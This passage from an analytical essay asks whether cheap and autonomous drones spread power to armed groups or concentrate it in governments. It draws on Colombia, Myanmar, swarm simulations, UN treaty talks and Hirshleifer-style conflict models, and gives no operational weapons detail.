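The Colombian government has responded more slowly than the armed groups have adapted. In October 2025 the army created a drone battalion of nearly 250 people. In early 2026 Petro's government announced a National Anti-Drone Shield that would cost about $1.7 billion, but never built it. The new defence minister said in November that the project had no secured funding and was not technically feasible. A bill to make drone owners register and outlaw drones equipped with explosives was still before the Senate in October 2025, although the ministries behind it had asked for it to be treated as urgent.

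Import controls may not achieve much. In late November 2026, police in Pasto, Colombia, seized three 3D printers that they said a FARC dissident faction was using to make propellers, frames and bomb parts. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major who has written a book on the subject, argues that groups began making drones because importing them legally became harder. A printer fits in an ordinary house, so police have trouble finding it.

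Mendoza believes that drones have given armed groups the advantage over the security forces. This seems too strong if only 4 per cent of their attacks succeed. Soldiers have lost the safety a fortified base used to give them, but the army still has aircraft and can go on the offensive. Amaya reports in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* that the United States has also agreed to lend Colombia three Reapers, large military drones that can carry out precision strikes. Colombia is testing its own armed drone, which can carry up to 18 pounds of explosives, according to WBHM's *Colombia deploys armed drones in escalating fight against drug gangs*.

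A government with drones can be much deadlier than the gangs it is fighting. Amaya, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that the security forces' drones in Haiti killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026. That is about 60 times as many deaths as Colombia's defence ministry attributed to drones in all of 2025. At least 60 of the dead in Haiti were children or adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. The Haitian state is one of the weakest in the Americas, so even a poor government can sometimes gain more from drones than its opponents.

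### Goals, rivals and suppliers

Myanmar's resistance gained far more from drones than Colombia's armed groups did, largely because their aims differed. The resistance wanted to drive the military out of fortified towns, and drones let it bomb them. Colombian groups want to move cocaine and gold and keep soldiers and competitors away, which they can do without taking a capital or toppling the government.

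The number of groups matters less than whom they are fighting. Myanmar has hundreds of armed groups, but Arnold describes the war as many groups fighting one enemy, and a success in one region made it easier for others to attack elsewhere. In Colombia, a group that weakens the army may make room for a rival that also has drones. Formal models of anarchy cover conflicts among many rivals more carefully. But Myanmar's alliance was fragile too. The three ethnic armies made no major push into the centre of the country once they had taken almost all of their home areas, and China pressed them to stop.

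Suppliers probably explain much of the difference in how quickly the two governments caught up. Myanmar's junta went from losing Operation 1027 to leading in drones in under two years. China could supply the junta while restricting supplies to its enemies, and Russia had recent experience from Ukraine. Colombia's armed groups are more spread out and harder to cut off. They buy drones through ordinary online shops, middlemen and smugglers, using income from drugs and mining. The junta was also close to collapse, which gave it a strong reason to hurry. Colombia's government has lengthy contracting procedures, and small drones do not threaten its survival as they threatened the junta's.

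So governments can catch up, but two cases are too few to tell how long it usually takes. African governments have hardly started, and most of their armies still have little defence against small drones.

### Whether rulers made concessions

The last of the five steps in the distribution thesis is that exposure makes rulers show restraint or bargain. Myanmar's junta is a fair test of this step because it lost control of most of the country and had reason to fear for its generals' lives. The nearest example of such a concession is a ceasefire that China brokered in January 2025 between the junta and the MNDAA, one of the three armies behind Operation 1027. The rebels already held north-eastern Shan State by then, and drones had helped them take it. But the deal resulted from their control of that territory and from Chinese pressure, and it also helped the junta by removing a strong opponent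 while the junta was recovering.

Myanmar's democracy movement got nothing comparable. The junta planned elections only for the areas it firmly controlled and, like Colombia's rulers, chose to use more force while under drone attack. In March 2026 its leader, Min Aung Hlaing, gave up command of the military as he prepared to become president. ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) found that arrests, arson and bombing then worsened. The new military chief regularly sends two to five jets at a time against a single target, according to Reuters' *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings, monitor warns, amid diplomatic push* (2026).

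### How little of this involves AI

People fly nearly all of these drones. UNMAS describes the Colombian ones as mainly remote-operated. Mendoza says a person can learn to fly one in a week, compared with a year or two for an ordinary aircraft. Some Colombians reportedly went to Ukraine to learn newer techniques, so armed groups still gain skills from experienced people.

Governments are slightly further ahead than armed groups on autonomy. In July 2025, Colombia's defence ministry presented an attack drone with an autonomous mode, though this may mean only that it can follow a route. ACLED describes some of the Myanmar junta's explosive drones as hovering, identifying targets and then attacking, but either software or a pilot watching a camera could be controlling them.

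Terminal guidance could matter a good deal in Myanmar as a way to counter jamming, which did much to end the resistance's advantage. For now, the junta probably uses AI mainly for surveillance. Chinese companies have supplied it with facial recognition and AI-enabled street cameras, which help it find opponents in the cities it still holds.

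## Fully autonomous drones: who gains when no pilot is needed

People still fly nearly all armed drones, by radio or through a cable. Pilots take time to train, usually fly one drone each, and may refuse an order. A fully autonomous drone has none of these limits. Supporters of the distribution thesis and of the concentration thesis both expect, with good reason, that such drones will prove them right.

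### What changes without a pilot

As Choussat explains, a drone that makes all its decisions on board has no human input to jam. Myanmar's resistance and the junta have both lost drones to jamming, so both would gain from such drones.

A small group that doesn't need a pilot would also have one fewer person to find and trust. The Caracas plotters exposed their plan by looking for partners. Governments run short of people too, as Russia and Myanmar's junta both have.

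The number of trained pilots a side has limits how many drones it can fly at once. If drones need no pilot, a side can fly as many as it can buy and maintain. Twenty militiamen could then launch hundreds of drones, but a government could launch hundreds of thousands. Governments often outspend their armed opponents by more than they outnumber them, so full autonomy probably helps governments more.

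A central point in Forethought's argument about coups is that machines cannot refuse orders. Small groups also face the risk of refusal, on a smaller scale than coup plotters. A recruit may lose his nerve, go to the police or decline, as the dissidents approached by the Caracas plotters did. Autonomous drones would reduce the number of recruits needed, and so the number of likely refusals, although the people who build and program the drones could still refuse to help a militia or a president.

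### From Slaughterbots to Choussat

The best-known portrayal of such weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the film, a defence contractor develops toy-sized drones that identify and kill people who match preset criteria. The drones can enter the US Senate and kill only one party's senators. Later, terrorists use them against students on a university campus.

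Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, called this "a real threat today". He was a computer security researcher who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones. He worried most about the lack of defences for civilians. The US military was paying for research on protecting convoys from swarms, but an army can accept costs and stray fire that a city cannot. A city needs a cheap defence that does not kill passers-by when a shot misses a drone.

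Others thought the film exaggerated the danger. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, replied with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and several colleagues answered that states have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones.

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin used arguments from both sides to set out the conditions for a global catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind them, and armies would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. All this would have to happen before anyone built an AI with general human abilities. He concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's survival but could help cause a collapse of civilisation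 in a new world war. An ordinary FPV drone still costs around $400, far above the price in Turchin's first condition.

Choussat, of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, makes a smaller claim that is harder to dismiss. He argues that attackers could soon use small autonomous drones to terrorise a city without needing any new technology. Software can already recognise and follow a person, and some drones can navigate inside buildings, an ability that rescuers use to look for hostages.

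According to Choussat, armies still use pilots because people on the battlefield try to fool drones. An autonomous drone has to tell a camouflaged enemy from a camouflaged friend, ignore decoys, and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Drones that work together also have to divide up these tasks. Someone who wants to kill civilians at random needs almost none of these abilities, because any person will do as a target. Choussat therefore thinks that AI too crude for an army may be good enough for a massacre. Fishman makes the same point about terrorists.

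Choussat says the remaining work is mostly integration, which means combining existing abilities in one small, cheap machine. That may be harder than he suggests, because Steckler found that recognition software performs worse when it has to run on a small drone. Choussat is also rather vague about timing, which matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare a defence. He calls the technology ready or very nearly ready, but also says it matters little whether cheap swarms become universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years.

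### Why rogue states might gain most

Choussat expects the United States and China to have fully autonomous drones first, because they have precision factories and the best AI for military research. But he thinks these drones would add little to their power, because both countries can already deter an attack with nuclear weapons and have other ways to kill someone far away.

He thinks a hostile state without nuclear weapons would gain more, because it could threaten a superpower's cities. He argues that chemical and biological weapons, the older alternatives, are poor deterrents. Chemical weapons are hard to use against a whole city, yet they provoke severe retaliation. Biological weapons act slowly and can spread back to the country that used them. A state could confine a drone attack to one place, which makes the threat more believable.

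This would make governments vulnerable to each other. A dictator who could threaten a foreign capital would be safer from foreign armies, but his subjects would be no better able to resist him. Choussat thinks, however, that terrorist groups might build such drones or get them from a friendly state. A group that got them from a state would depend on that state, as Myanmar's resistance depended on China.

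His claim about deterrence is also the least tested part of his argument. A threat deters only if the other side believes the weapon will work, and nobody has seen this one work. Iran had thousands of one-way attack drones before the war of 2026, and they did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking.

### Why nobody has carried out such an attack

Nine years after the film, there is no record of an attack like the one it imagined. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that even campaigners for a ban say armies have used drones that strike independently in some instances but have not deployed them widely. This is useful evidence because the campaigners have good reason to stress the danger.

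The absence of such attacks counts against Weaver's description of the threat in 2017 more than against Choussat's argument. If the technology became good enough only around 2025, terrorists have had little time to use it. A rifle or a vehicle is also easier to get than an autonomous drone and more likely to work, and the groups most willing to kill at random are not always good at engineering.

Kherson is a more telling test. Russia deliberately attacks civilians there, has plenty of drones and engineers, and has used drones that appear to choose their own targets. By Choussat's reasoning, Kherson should be one of the first places where pilots become unnecessary, yet people still fly the drones used to hunt pedestrians. Russian commanders may want their pilots to get practice, or may already have enough pilots. Still, the lack of automation in attacks on the easiest kind of target suggests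 that the remaining work is difficult or that the benefits are small.

The drone strikes on Kherson also suggest that each drone would do less harm than the film implies. Most hurt no civilians, even with a human choosing the target. But residents there are used to taking cover, so a surprise attack on an unprepared city would probably kill more people per drone.

### Whether cheap defences would work

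Choussat concedes that defenders stop a large share of today's drones, and that three quarters of some types never reach their targets. But much of that defence is jamming, which would lose most of its value against fully autonomous drones.

Interceptor drones cost far less than missiles but more than the smallest attack drones. If defenders fire one $3,000 interceptor at each $500 drone and stop 87 per cent of them, the cost-exchange ratio is about 5, compared with 0.07 against Shaheds. Small drones are also harder to detect, especially among buildings. Choussat says that armies mostly keep physical interception for larger drones with predictable routes, and treat it as a last resort against small ones.

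A government protecting one palace or one summit meeting could accept a ratio of 5. Nets, closed doors and armed guards would also help. Choussat grants that defences can work locally, but objects that nobody can install them across a whole city in advance. If he is right, autonomy would make ordinary people more vulnerable while leaving leaders fairly well protected, at least as long as they stay behind their defences.

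### The advantage of satellites and data

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a Carnegie AI Safety newsletter article, makes the opposite forecast. It accepts that terminal guidance has helped weaker armies, because a module costing $150 to $620 gives them a kind of strike they could not otherwise afford, but it predicts that this will not last.

The next step, according to the article, is a drone that carries a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model would direct the drone's vision and steering software and could plan a whole mission from launch to impact. One person could command many such drones in ordinary language, and the drones could also communicate with one another.

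A model like this makes good decisions only if it has good information about where the targets are, what is guarding them and whether they have moved. The United States gathers this information from satellites, F-35 jets and intelligence agencies. In 2024 Maven, the American military's system for combining such data, had 179 live feeds. China is building a comparable network. A smaller country might be able to afford the drones and the model but not the means of gathering this information.

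According to the article, this advantage should also make wars faster. In the opening strikes on Iran, it suggests, sending data out of the country for analysis and an order back could have taken hours, during which Iran launched its own missiles and drones. Drones already waiting overhead could receive the data directly and attack within minutes. That would leave the enemy less time to hit back and people less time to check the decision.

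All of this is conjecture, since the article gives no example of an army using such drones. A small drone has little room for the computer and battery that a language model needs. Weaker states can also get information without owning satellites, as Ukraine does with its shared battlefield map.

Still, the argument is probably right about wars between armies. It is consistent with Choussat's argument, which is about attackers who don't care whom they kill. Satellites are very useful for finding a mobile missile launcher but almost useless for finding a crowd. The more precisely an attacker has to choose a target, the more the attack depends on information that strong states have and weak groups lack.

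Governments have a similar advantage over their own citizens. A drone sent to kill a particular dissident needs data on what he looks like and where he goes. A government with identity records and street cameras often has this data already, but the dissident rarely knows as much about the president.

### Amodei and the number of fingers on the button

Dario Amodei worries most about what an autocrat could do with this combination. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a swarm in which powerful AI controls the drones locally and "an even more powerful AI" coordinates them across the world (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a force would need very few people at any level.

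According to The Decoder, he thinks autocracies could use four technologies to oppress their citizens: drone swarms, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that gives strategic advice. These would reinforce one another, since surveillance can find the opponents whom the drones then threaten.

Amodei thinks democracies should use AI in defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He finds autonomous weapons a hard case because they also have legitimate defensive uses. According to The Decoder, his main concern about them is that there may be too few "fingers on the button", leaving hardly anyone able to refuse an order. Like Forethought's argument, this concern applies to an elected president as much as to a dictator.

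He has also warned that misused AI could let one leader control an army of 10 million drones, according to Business Today (2026). Many governments could acquire that many. At $400 each, 10 million FPV drones would cost $4 billion, about the price of 1,000 Patriot missiles, and Ukraine already makes millions a year. A billion drones would cost $400 billion, which few governments could consider spending.

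Coordination is a much bigger obstacle. No army has shown that it can direct thousands of drones together without pilots, let alone millions. Somebody also has to store, charge, repair and launch them. Unless machines take over that work, a ruler with 10 million drones would still depend on many technicians, who could refuse to do it.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate. Critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of spreading fear to limit competition, and it has held a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. But Anthropic has also acted against that interest by refusing to let customers use its AI for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while American officials were pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful uses". Such a rule restrains a government only if the government has no other supplier.

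### A simulated battle between two swarms

If both sides have autonomous drones, the outcome may depend on the number and quality of each side's drones. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues studied this with computer simulations in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026). Most of the researchers work at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university.

In their simulated battle, a swarm of attackers flies towards a valuable target, and a swarm of defenders takes off from the target to meet them. The attackers try to fly around the defenders, while the defenders head for the middle of the attacking swarm. Every drone is armed and shoots at the nearest enemy, and its shots are less likely to succeed at longer distances. The researchers varied the size of each swarm and the range and firing rate of its weapons. They measured what share of the attackers survived, averaging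 the results from five random starting positions for each combination.

With few defenders, nearly all the attackers survived. As the number of defenders rose past a critical level, the survivors fell towards zero. The researchers call this level the effective size of the attacking swarm. Let *N* be the number of attackers, *r* the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders', and *q* the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers'. When *q* is above about 0.6, the effective size *S* is roughly

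*S* = 5 × e^(−1.8*q*) × *N* × *r*^0.6

The defenders need about twice this number to succeed. The table applies the formula to 50 attackers.

| Defenders' rate of fire | Defenders' weapon range | Defenders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the attackers' | Same as the attackers' | 83 |
| Twice the attackers' | Same as the attackers' | 55 |
| Twice the attackers' | Two thirds of the attackers' | 99 |

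The number of attackers matters more than how fast they fire. Doubling their number doubles the number of defenders needed, but doubling their rate of fire increases the defenders needed by only about half. Even when both sides have identical weapons, the defence needs a larger swarm, partly because only the attackers dodge.

These totals are rough. At least a fifth of the attackers would survive even against the recommended number of defenders, according to the curve Clark and colleagues fitted to their results.

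The most surprising result is that when the defenders' weapon range falls below a certain threshold, the effective size of the attacking swarm jumps by a factor of 10 to 100, so adding a few more defenders no longer helps. This is probably because attackers steer around defenders at a distance, and defenders whose weapons cannot cover that distance rarely hit anything. An interceptor drone that has to ram its target has almost no weapon range, so today's interceptors might do much worse against drones that dodge than against Shaheds.

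The researchers stress that their rule holds only for this scenario and that nobody has yet tested it on real drones. They also didn't vary the distance at which attackers dodge, so they could not say how the minimum range depends on it. Within those limits, the result favours whoever can build the most drones, which would usually be a government, provided that the drones' weapons reach far enough. A small group might still overwhelm one poorly defended place, because a government can't keep a larger swarm ready everywhere.

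### What is cheap to copy and what is not

On-board recognition is the easiest part of an autonomous drone to copy. Once written, the software costs almost nothing to duplicate, and anyone can download a basic version. Choussat puts the price of a guidance module at about $500, which is higher than most estimates but still affordable for many armed groups.

Mass production is much harder to copy, and even Ukraine needs foreign money and Chinese parts to do it. An armed group can assemble some drones in a workshop, but police can raid it and suppliers can cut off the parts. Intelligence about a well-guarded target is also hard to get, and buying it is even harder.

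The ability to coordinate a swarm of drones may not stay rare. In 2017 Weaver reported that students at US military academies were already writing software for competitions between swarms, and he thought advanced engineering students were capable of this work. Swarms were still immature in Ukraine in 2026, so moving from student contests to the battlefield has evidently been difficult. But coordination depends largely on software, and a working system, unlike a factory, could be leaked or stolen.

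Killing strangers at random requires little more than a drone that can recognize people. An assassin also needs intelligence about the target, and a rebel army trying to defeat a government needs mass production and probably coordination too. Autonomy is therefore likely to make it easier to murder civilians well before it makes it easier to threaten a ruler.

### Treaty talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, found that the talks had made limited progress because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is and how to regulate it.

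In July 2026, Choussat complained that the UN had not settled what autonomy meant. A group of government experts made some progress on 4 September, when they agreed on a description. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

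The wording doesn't make clear which systems count. It refers to what a system can do, so a drone that can choose its own targets would seem to count even if a pilot normally chooses them. EJIL: Talk! points out that it might also cover a distant sensor merely because the sensor's data could reach an autonomous weapon. A drone with only terminal guidance would probably not count, since a human selects the target.

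On 29 October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Russia have said they would prefer voluntary guidelines.

That vote overstates support for binding rules, because the resolution called only for "an instrument". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Partway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, the group counted 98 states there in favour of one (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

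The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News reported that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026, however. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others support.

Even a successful treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The convention has 128 parties, which leaves out about a third of the UN's members. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which wants the talks to move elsewhere, argues that the convention deals with the conduct of war and so largely ignores human rights violations and the spread of weapons to non-state armed groups. That would leave gaps in the rules for two of the users people fear most, terrorist groups and rulers who turn drones on their own citizens.

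The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control. This ban would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*. If states obeyed it, there would be fewer such weapons for anyone else to buy or steal. Choussat doubts that governments could enforce limits on production, because drones are made from consumer parts and have many legitimate uses.

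## Whether equal power to kill leads to order or anarchy

If no treaty can keep cheap autonomous drones away from armed groups, people who fear the drones will have to rely partly on one another's restraint. The fifth and last step of the distribution thesis is that they can, because rulers who know that the weak can kill them will hold back or bargain. Many people credit mutual vulnerability with keeping the peace between nuclear powers, but Hobbes thought it made people fight until they set up a sovereign. Whether it leads to restraint or fighting depends on conditions such as how much anyone gains by attacking first and whether the victim can tell who attacked.

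### The fear of being struck first

Distrust can start a fight that neither side wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot and so will shoot first.

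In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), the philosopher Gregory Kavka developed Hobbes's argument that equal power to kill leads to anarchy. He called the people who enjoy conquest dominators and everyone else moderates. Moderates who can't tell which of their neighbours are dominators also have a reason to attack first.

A simple game shows how much suspicion it takes. A and B each choose to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table lists A's payoff first.

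| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Both sides do best if both wait, and the worst outcome for either is to wait while the other strikes. Let *p* be the chance that B strikes. A can expect 3(1 − *p*) from waiting and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* from striking, so striking is better for A once *p* is above 1/2. Peace lasts if both sides expect it, and so does war, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

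Suppose that A can strike cheaply and that B probably won't find out who did it. Striking alone might then be worth 2.8 to A, and the threshold falls to 1/6. A still prefers peace, but a much smaller suspicion is enough to make him attack. In general, if striking alone is worth *s*, the threshold is (3 − *s*)/(4 − *s*). At *s* = 3, any suspicion is enough. Above 3, A does better by striking even if he trusts B completely, and the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma.

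Better protection has the opposite effect. If nets and shelters raise the payoff for the side that waits and gets hit from 0 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7. A cheap defence against drones can therefore make attacks less likely as well as less harmful, provided both sides have it.

Striking alone is worth nearly as much as peace only if the strike more or less finishes the enemy. Few drone attacks on states come close to doing so. Ukraine destroyed perhaps 10 to 15 Russian bombers in one morning, and Russia went on firing missiles. A drone that kills a rival gang leader might end the conflict. The game therefore fits relations between subjects (the first kind of equality drawn from Hobbes) better than relations between states. The game also leaves out future dealings between the two sides. Neighbours who meet every day have a further reason to wait, because attacking each other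 would lose them years of possible cooperation.

The game also assumes that A knows whom to strike. A ruler who fears attack by strangers usually doesn't. If each of ten strangers has a 5 per cent chance of planning to kill him, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them is. That is far above 1/6, but he doesn't know which stranger to strike, so he must either attack all ten or find out more about them.

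### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) asks when rivals with no common power above them can continue to coexist. Hirshleifer, an economist, distinguished anarchy from chaos. Under anarchy, rivals hold and defend something, and their relations follow a pattern that can last. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He contrasted anarchy with "amorphy", in which nobody holds anything for long, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

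Each contender in the model divides his resources between production and fighting. Fighting effort includes guards and walls as well as attacks. A contender's share of the total resources depends on his effort *F* compared with everyone else's:

share of contender *i* = *F*ᵢ^*m* / (sum of *F*^*m* over all contenders)

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness parameter*, which measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in resources. If one rival makes twice the effort of the other, he ends up with about 1.4 times as many resources when *m* is 0.5, twice as many when *m* is 1, and four times as many when *m* is 2.

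Each side uses those resources to fight the next round, so the effect of *m* compounds. Suppose two rivals spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but one starts with 55 per cent of the total. With *m* = 0.5, his share falls to 52.5 per cent after one round and keeps moving towards half. With *m* = 1, it stays at 55 per cent. With *m* = 2, it rises to 60 per cent, then 69, then 83, then 96. Anarchy is therefore stable only if *m* is below 1, because only then do small leads shrink.

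*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* gives two conditions for anarchy to be stable. Returns to fighting effort must diminish strongly, and incomes must be high enough for the contenders to survive.

The model also gives the cost of living like this. Let *f* be the fraction of his resources that a contender spends on fighting. His effort is *f* times the resources he holds, and those resources depend in turn on his effort, so a higher *f* feeds back on itself. Once the shares settle, the ratio between two contenders' shares equals the ratio of their *f*'s raised to the power *m*/(1 − *m*). Each contender picks the *f* that maximises what he produces, which is (1 − *f*) times his share. For *N* equal contenders, the result is

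*f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*)

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Two contenders | Ten contenders | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 78% | 80% |

With *m* = 0.5, ten contenders each spend 47 per cent of their resources on fighting. Each then produces about 5.3 per cent of what the whole group could produce in complete peace, instead of 10 per cent. If a contender needs 6 per cent to stay alive, all ten could survive in peace but not in anarchy.

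"Stable" here means only that the rivals go on existing. Someone who hopes that drones will produce order through equality can take some comfort from Hirshleifer's result that equal rivals need not destroy one another, but those rivals may still fight constantly, and they certainly waste a good deal.

### Whether drones raise the number of contenders or the decisiveness of fighting

Cheap drones have probably raised *N* somewhat, because groups that could not otherwise have resisted an army now can. ACLED's count of armed groups with drones overstates this increase, because many of those groups were already fighting and few are close to the equality with a government that the formula requires.

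Even a large rise in *N* has a limited effect, because the fraction that equal contenders devote to fighting never exceeds *m*. At *m* = 0.5, going from two contenders to ten raises this fraction from 33 to 47 per cent. With two contenders, raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.8 doubles it. Eggert and a co-author found that when the number of people in a contest also affects how productive their work is, each person's welfare can first rise and then fall as the group grows.

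The effect of drones on *m* is harder to judge. According to *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), a function that favours the richer side describes conventional war best, and one that favours the poorer side suits guerrilla war. On Ukraine's front line, drones seem to have made a conventional war more like a guerrilla war in this respect. Russia, the larger side, has attacked continually but took only about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 18 months. Extra effort achieves little when drones can hit any concentration of soldiers.

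Autonomous swarms might reverse this. A high *m* means that a modest advantage in numbers decides the outcome, as it does in the simulated battle by Clark and colleagues when the defending swarm is near its critical size. Amodei's "unbeatable army" of drones would be an extreme case, in which anarchy would end because one side had won.

So the two theses rest partly on different values of *m*. The distribution thesis requires weapons that many people can afford and that are not very decisive, while the concentration thesis applies when superior resources win outright. Both could hold in turn, if piloted drones add contenders now and coordinated swarms eliminate them later. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for a low *m* today, but it is only one war, and foreign aid has also offset Russia's advantage in resources.

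### Why the poorer side fights harder

The formula for equal contenders doesn't cover a militia facing a government. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* describes an earlier model of Hirshleifer's that allows for unequal sides. Each side divides its resources between making weapons and producing goods, and the two then split all the goods in proportion to their weapons.

Suppose the richer side has 200 units and the poorer has 100. Each does best by spending 75 on guns. They make 150 units of butter with the rest, and each takes 75, so the richer side ends up no better off than the poorer. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. It arises because the poorer side gives up little by neglecting production and can gain a lot by taking from its rival. He thought it helped explain how small countries had fought much larger ones to a standstill, as in Vietnam.

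The two sides end up with equal incomes only while the richer has less than about three times the resources of the poorer. Beyond that, the poorer side puts everything into guns and still ends up with less. If the richer side starts with 1,000 units of resources and the poorer with 100, their incomes are about 537 and 232, so a ten-to-one gap in resources becomes a gap of about 2.3 to one in income.

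This limit depends on how decisive fighting is, measured by *m*, which is 1 in the example. If *m* is 0.5, the poorer side can match a rival up to five times as rich, but if *m* is 2, it can match only a rival up to twice as rich. A weak group therefore benefits most from weapons that are cheap and indecisive. FPV drones fit that description reasonably well, but autonomous swarms fit it rather poorly.

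The model overstates what the weak can gain, because it treats everything either side produces as open to seizure. A militia can tax some villages, but it can't take a share of the whole national economy just by buying drones.

### When complete peace is possible

In both of these models, each side always gains from putting some effort into fighting, because a side with even one gun takes everything from a rival with none. But this result comes from assuming that shares depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that such formulas are only one of two basic families. In the other, shares depend on the difference between the efforts, so a side with no guns still keeps something.

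Caruso describes work by the economist Stergios Skaperdas, who found that with this small change, both sides may spend nothing on arms. This is more likely when weapons are not very effective and when the two sides would give up similar amounts by arming. If they would give up very different amounts, one side may arm while the other doesn't, and the unarmed side accepts a smaller share. Skaperdas concluded that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate.

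*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyzes the same family of models in full and finds four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. In these models, better weapons often drive conflict and less often resolve it. The results are mathematical and don't come from a survey of past wars, but they give some reason to doubt that a more effective weapon will bring peace merely because both sides have it.

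### What deterrence needs

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to make the attacker regret it. It works only if the victim knows who attacked and can reach something the attacker values. The victim must still be able to hit back after the attack, or the attacker can disarm him by striking first.

Drones best meet the last of these conditions. They are small and numerous, and their owners can scatter them, so an enemy can hardly destroy them all at once. Weeks of American and Israeli bombing did not stop Iran from launching them. But the police can disarm a small cell completely with one raid, which gives a government a strong reason to act before the cell does.

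Large drones are easier to connect to an attacker than small ones. A Shahed shows up on radar and leaves wreckage with markings. American intelligence agencies were unsure who had sent the small drones that exploded over the Kremlin in 2023. A pilot may be in another country, and a drone that flies itself has no radio link to trace.

Anonymity helps an attacker who wants to kill, and it lowers the first-strike threshold to 1/6, but it makes drones a poor tool for winning concessions. A ruler can't bargain with somebody he can't find, and he has no reason to think that meeting a demand will end the danger. To get anything from him, the attackers have to identify themselves, show that they can attack again, and convince him that they will stop if he agrees, but once he knows who they are, he can retaliate.

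Governments can threaten rebel armies more easily than terrorists because rebel armies have more to lose. Myanmar's ethnic armies hold towns, for example, and Colombia's armed groups hold smuggling routes. A small terrorist cell has much less that a government can threaten, especially if its members expect to die. Governments sometimes respond by punishing people close to the suspects, as Venezuela did after the Caracas attack.

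States meet all three conditions more often than other actors, but even they can't rely on deterrence. Retaliation has to hurt the people who decide whether to attack more than they expect to gain. Iran's drones could not reach Washington, and they did not prevent the attack of February 2026.

### Strong states at the centre and disorder at the edges

Drones might affect different parts of the world in opposite ways if deterrence works between some parties and fails between others. Stephen Sims forecasts roughly this in The New Atlantis. He expects governments to lose control of large areas that were already fragile, leaving states that exist in name but don't keep order. Warlords with drones and local support might take over in such places, or companies backed by a great power might, much as the Hudson's Bay Company governed large parts of North America for the British Empire.

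Sims expects the states of Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia to adapt, using AI surveillance to spot discontent before anyone acts on it. He compares them to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralised and purposeful in what it kept. He says liberals who see the result as a technological police state "will be right", but suggests that such a state may be needed to prevent something worse. He also worries that people would lose the ability to think freely under it.

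Sims calls this a thought experiment and acknowledges that possibly none of it will happen. His main examples are operations by states, so they are weak evidence about warlords. Myanmar fits his pattern only in part. It fragmented, as he expects such countries to do, but its central government then won back towns and roads with Chinese and Russian help, so a weak state with a strong patron may hold on for a long time.

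*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways a free country could fail if AI could match or beat humans at every kind of decision. It builds on the "narrow corridor" idea of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a society stays free only while its state is strong enough to enforce the law and its people are strong enough to restrain the state. The state might use AI to watch and control everyone (a "despotic Leviathan"). Or private groups might become so capable that people stopped regarding the state as legitimate, and it could no longer govern (an "absent Leviathan").

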